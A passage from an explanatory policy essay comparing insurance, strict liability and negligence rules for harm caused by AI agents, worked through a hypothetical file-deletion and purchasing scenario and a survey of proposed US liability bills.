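Insurers may also be unwilling to sell the policies. Many American insurers have been adding AI exclusions, and a legal duty to buy insurance that nobody sells amounts to a ban. US states faced a similar problem with high-risk motorists and set up schemes that make insurers share them. A state could do the same for agents, or start by requiring insurance only for agents with risky permissions, such as the power to delete other people's files.

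Some operators would ignore the requirement. Someone who builds an agent at home on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, is the agent's deployer, and no company can check that they are insured. The anonymous operator of MJ Rathbun would probably not have bought a policy. Britain's motor insurers fund a body that compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. AI insurers could fund something similar, but careful customers would then be paying for other people's agents.

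Even universal insurance would not help the supplier if the software firm had taken reasonable care, because the firm's insurer would then owe nothing, no matter when the loss occurred.

### Strict liability, with recovery afterwards

Strict liability would deal with that case by making one party pay for harm an agent causes and letting that party recover the money from whoever was at fault. IMDA's working group considered two versions. In one, a group of companies would share liability, so a victim could claim against any of them and a court would divide the cost later. In the other, the law would choose one company to pay up front, based on its wealth or closeness to the accident.

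Some members thought *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case from 1868, was a useful comparison. Water from a landowner's burst reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine, and the landowner had to pay even though he had not been careless. Other members were wary of treating AI agents as dangerous things. An agent that can only read a calendar hardly seems dangerous, but one that can permanently delete strangers' files seems more so, so a sensible law might depend on the agent's permissions.

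The rule's main advantage is that victims no longer need to work out what went wrong inside the agent. The supplier would have to show that the agent deleted its files, but could leave the laboratory and the software firm to argue about training data and missing confirmation screens. Those companies have the evidence and can afford the experts.

IMDA's group worried that open-ended liability would deter companies from offering agents, because an agent's mistakes can spread widely and unpredictably. It suggested limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer sales, capping the amount, or covering only victims within one or two steps of the agent. The supplier is one step from the deletion. A shop that loses sales because the supplier cannot make its chairs is two steps away, and could get nothing under a one-step limit.

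Members also seem to have overstated the risk that strict liability would treat firms that invested in safety no better than those that had not. Suppose the 30-day bin costs the software firm $50 per customer each year and cuts its expected claims from $200 to $20. Under strict liability, the firm saves $130 per customer by adding the bin. Under negligence, it saves that money only if victims are likely to sue and prove that going without a bin was careless. Strict liability can therefore encourage more care than negligence, especially where carelessness is hard to prove.

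The group's concern about users is more convincing. Someone who knows another party will pay may connect more accounts and be less careful. Letting the payer recover its losses from careless users would help, but few companies will sue a customer over $8,000.

Choosing who should pay first is also hard. A laboratory usually has the most money, but it would have to charge all its customers for accidents that only some of them could prevent. The software firm is closer to the accident, but it might go bankrupt while waiting to recover its money in court.

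Open-weight models make the choice even harder. Their developers may earn nothing from the people who download them, and cannot correct or recall the copies. If developers had to pay for every accident, some would stop publishing models, which would hurt small firms that rely on free ones. A template product-liability bill for US states by the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, treats developers of the most advanced models as manufacturers unless a third party has substantially altered the model. This exception is fair to the developer, but the victim may then have to look for whoever altered the model, who could be as hard to find as MJ Rathbun's operator.

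In a separate model bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) proposes strict liability for frontier developers, but only for catastrophic harm. Start-ups, deployers and users would be exempt. This would avoid most of the burden on small firms and everyday products, but it would not help a supplier who had lost $40,000.

### Negligence, one case at a time

Under negligence law, a court can consider what each party knew and could have done, so it need not hold a hobbyist to the standard of a laboratory. Publishing an open-weight model with honest warnings might well count as reasonable care. Legislators also wouldn't have to define an "agent" in a statute that could be out of date within a year. Most of IMDA's group thought existing judge-made law could handle many cases, although victims would often struggle to prove their claims.

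The supplier might need lawyers and a technical expert to claim $40,000 from two companies that blame each other, which could easily cost more than the loss. In a statement to US senators, LawAI, a legal research institute, said that existing law would work well in some respects but could penalise the wrong people and leave victims uncompensated. It warned that courts "may be slow to respond" because they are limited to the facts of individual cases. Agents may have changed considerably by the time an appeal court decides what counted as careful in 2026.

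A ruling in one case can still help later victims, and insurers will adjust their prices once they know what courts expect. But rulings about carelessness cannot help a victim when everyone was careful.

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that existing law needs adjustment rather than replacement. Herbosch asks which liability rules would benefit society most, and finds that AI mostly resembles traditional products. The exceptions are systems that are unusually complex or opaque, and those that mostly benefit people who don't pay for them.

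MJ Rathbun's original job was to fix bugs in free scientific software, which could help thousands of people who pay the agent's operator nothing. If operators had to pay for every accident, however careful they had been, they might switch off agents that did far more good than harm. This is an argument against very broad strict liability, particularly for volunteers.

Herbosch also proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, like a kettle's cracked handle. The laboratory would then be liable however careful it had been. If the importer's agent deleted the files because its training had barely covered shared folders, the supplier would not have to propose a safer design, which a design defect claim might require. The supplier would still have to show what the training data lacked, and the laboratory holds that information.

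Herbosch draws on medical malpractice law to deal with uncertain causes. Doctors often cannot say whether a patient would have recovered with better treatment, and some American courts compensate the patient for the lost chance of recovery. A court could treat agents similarly. If a confirmation screen would have prevented 60 per cent of deletions like the importer's, the court could award the supplier 60 per cent of $40,000, or $24,000, without deciding whether the screen would have prevented the deletion that night.

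Herbosch wants the law to reflect how much control each victim has. A driver may choose to use an automated car, while a hospital patient may not know that AI is involved in their treatment. The importer resembles the driver because it chose the agent and decided what to connect, while the supplier resembles the patient. This comparison supports giving the supplier an easier claim than the importer, even when the same software firm caused both losses.

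Herbosch was writing about AI that performs "specific, targeted tasks". The comparison with ordinary products fits less well now that one agent can keep accounts, buy furniture and find flaws in other companies' software. Unlike a kettle's manufacturer, the developer of a general-purpose agent cannot list most of the ways people will use it.

### The importer's losses under each rule

The table below applies the four rules to the importer's three losses. It keeps the earlier guesses that the software firm's default schedule started the 02:00 run, that a court put 60 per cent of the blame for the chairs on the firm, and that the firm's advertising encouraged a two-minute approval. It also assumes that victims can prove fault and every company can pay. The new laws protect customers as well as outsiders and override the $2,400 cap in the firm's contract, but ordinary negligence law does not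 override the cap. Under strict liability, the laboratory pays first. Under every rule, the victim bears its own share of the fault.

| Loss | Rule | Who pays first | Who recovers afterwards | Left with the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's files, $40,000 | First payer by phase | Software firm's insurer, $36,000 | Insurer recovers $8,000 from importer | $4,000 |
| Supplier's files, $40,000 | One payer at all times | Software firm's insurer, $36,000 | Insurer recovers $8,000 from importer | $4,000 |
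| Supplier's files, $40,000 | Strict liability | Laboratory, $36,000 | Laboratory recovers $28,000 from firm and $8,000 from importer | $4,000 |
| Supplier's files, $40,000 | Negligence | Firm, $28,000, and importer, $8,000, after a lawsuit or settlement | Nobody | $4,000 |
| Unwanted chairs, $90,000 | First payer by phase | Firm's insurer, $54,000 | Nobody | $36,000 |
| Unwanted chairs, $90,000 | One payer at all times | Firm's insurer, $54,000 | Nobody | $36,000 |
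| Unwanted chairs, $90,000 | Strict liability | Laboratory, $54,000 | Laboratory recovers $54,000 from firm | $36,000 |
| Unwanted chairs, $90,000 | Negligence | Firm, $2,400 | Nobody | $87,600 |
| Customs penalty, $25,000 | First payer by phase | Importer, $25,000, because it accepted the form | Importer recovers $17,500 from firm | $7,500 |
| Customs penalty, $25,000 | One payer at all times | Firm's insurer, $17,500 | Nobody | $7,500 |
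| Customs penalty, $25,000 | Strict liability | Laboratory, $17,500 | Laboratory recovers $17,500 from firm | $7,500 |
| Customs penalty, $25,000 | Negligence | Importer, because the chairs used up the cap | Nobody | $25,000 |

The supplier eventually collects $36,000 under every rule, though it might wait years under negligence. The contract matters more to the importer than the order of payment does. If the new laws protected only outsiders and left the cap in place, the importer would bear $112,600 of its own $115,000 in losses under all four rules.

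The supplier's result depends heavily on the assumption that somebody was careless and can pay. The next table shows the results without that assumption. In it, the two insurance rules cover only insurance and leave negligence law unchanged, and the phase-based rule has an added ride-hail-style backstop. Each company pays only for its own share of the fault.

| Rule | Supplier collects if no company was careless | Supplier collects if the software firm is bankrupt and uninsured |
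|---|---|---|
| First payer by phase, with a backstop | $0 | $36,000 |
| One payer at all times, without a backstop | $0 | $8,000 |
| Strict liability on the laboratory | $36,000 | $36,000 |
| Negligence | $0 | $8,000 |

Making a wealthy laboratory strictly liable works best here, but the laboratory would then pay for many accidents that its customers were better placed to prevent. A combination of deployer liability, insurance and an industry fund could compensate the supplier just as reliably. The deployer would owe outsiders compensation up to a cap, without proof of carelessness and whatever the agent was doing at the time. The deployer's insurer would pay first, and the industry fund would pay if the deployer was uninsured or nobody could identify it.

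The phase would then matter only when the insurer tried to recover money from the user or the laboratory. A missing log entry might cost the insurer $8,000, but it would not affect the supplier's payment. The supplier would still need some evidence that an agent had deleted its files. To claim from an insurer instead of the fund, it would also need evidence of whose agent it was.

A cap would keep the insurance affordable but leave some victims without full compensation, as the ride-hail limits do. With a $100,000 cap, a company that lost $400,000 of data would have to sue and prove negligence to recover the other $300,000. That right to sue would be worth protecting, because AI companies may ask for immunity in exchange for buying insurance, much as Uber and Lyft have sought protection from lawsuits in 2026. To spare hobbyists and small firms, legislators could apply the scheme only to agents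 that can make payments, change other people's data or enter other people's systems.

Customers would mostly stay outside the scheme, since they can choose an agent and set its spending limit. But a $2,400 cap on a firm's liability for failures it could easily prevent is hard to defend, particularly if every supplier insists on such a cap. Legislators could set a higher minimum liability for those failures without making the firm insure every bad purchase.

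### What have US lawmakers proposed?

The Trump administration would rather rely on lawsuits than write new safety rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety was to make creators "liable for what they build and generate". Eastland reports that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, believe existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Trump has also said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On 9 October, his AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm.

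This approach has the weaknesses of case-by-case negligence. "Creators" could mean the laboratory or the software firm, and existing law does not clearly specify which. The main US hacking law also requires intent, as Stanciuc points out, which is hard to prove when an agent acts on its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, yet "no one could be liable under current law".

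Several proposals in Congress would change that:

- **The CLAIM Act** comes closest to strict liability. Representative Lori Trahan released it as a discussion draft on 7 October, and Targeted News Service's *Trahan Unveils CLAIM Act Discussion Draft to Hold AI Developers Accountable* (2026) gives its full name as the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.
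- **The SAFE AI Act** is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that it would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.
- **A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy** would make the operators and developers of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Stanciuc describes the developers' liability as depending on whether they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills.

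The supplier could probably use either of the two House drafts, because the supplier was a third party and nobody intended the deletion. The importer could not easily use them for its chairs or its penalty. The Hawley–Murphy bill addresses incidents like the Hugging Face breach, but it would probably not cover the deleted files, since the agent used access that the importer had granted.

The SAFE AI Act was still a draft on 4 December, with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law. Two other frontier AI bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, focus on testing models and letting the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three would override stronger state laws.

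The AI LEAD Act, proposed in 2025, divides liability between developers and deployers in more detail. It would allow suits against developers for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and selling an unreasonably dangerous product, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Deployers could be liable if they modify or misuse a system, but they could ask a court to dismiss the claim if the developer is available and solvent, as National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains.

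That resembles the ride-hail backstop in reverse. The developer is the main defendant, and the victim can sue the deployer if the developer has disappeared or run out of money. But the deployer is still liable only if it modified or misused the agent, so a victim could have no one to recover from if the developer is bankrupt and the deployer did neither.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* addresses harm to a "business or consumer", so being a company would not bar the importer's claim, as it would under the EU's product liability directive. The bill also has a section on "unconscionable liability limitations", which could give the importer an argument against the $2,400 cap. According to a separate committee summary, claimants would have up to four years from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. That would help anyone whose agent's mistake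 surfaced long after handoff.

The RISE Act would move in the other direction, protecting developers from liability if they publish enough about their models. VentureBeat reports that developers would have to disclose training data, test results, limitations and known failures, and update this information within 30 days of a new version or newly discovered flaw. Reckless developers would lose the protection. Doctors, lawyers and other professionals who use the models would remain liable to their patients and clients under the usual standards.

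Better disclosure would make a professional's check more useful, but the RISE Act could also leave nobody to pay for some harms after handoff. Suppose a developer discloses that its model occasionally misreads scans, and a careful doctor relies on a misreading that no reasonable doctor would have caught. The Act would protect the developer, and the doctor was not negligent, so the patient may have nobody to sue.

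State bills are similarly divided. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes some that would make developers and deployers jointly liable, and others that would protect companies that follow recognised risk-management practices. Joint liability would help a victim who can't tell which company caused the accident. Protecting companies that follow recognised practices would reward precautions but might leave that victim without compensation.

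Other federal drafts would impose a duty of care, which is close to ordinary negligence. The Trump America AI Act, a draft from March, would require both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026). It would override certain state AI rules but let states provide stronger protection. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators were working on another draft, with a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models. That draft would also override state AI laws. If those included California's AB 316, defendants there might again be able to argue that an agent had acted on its own.
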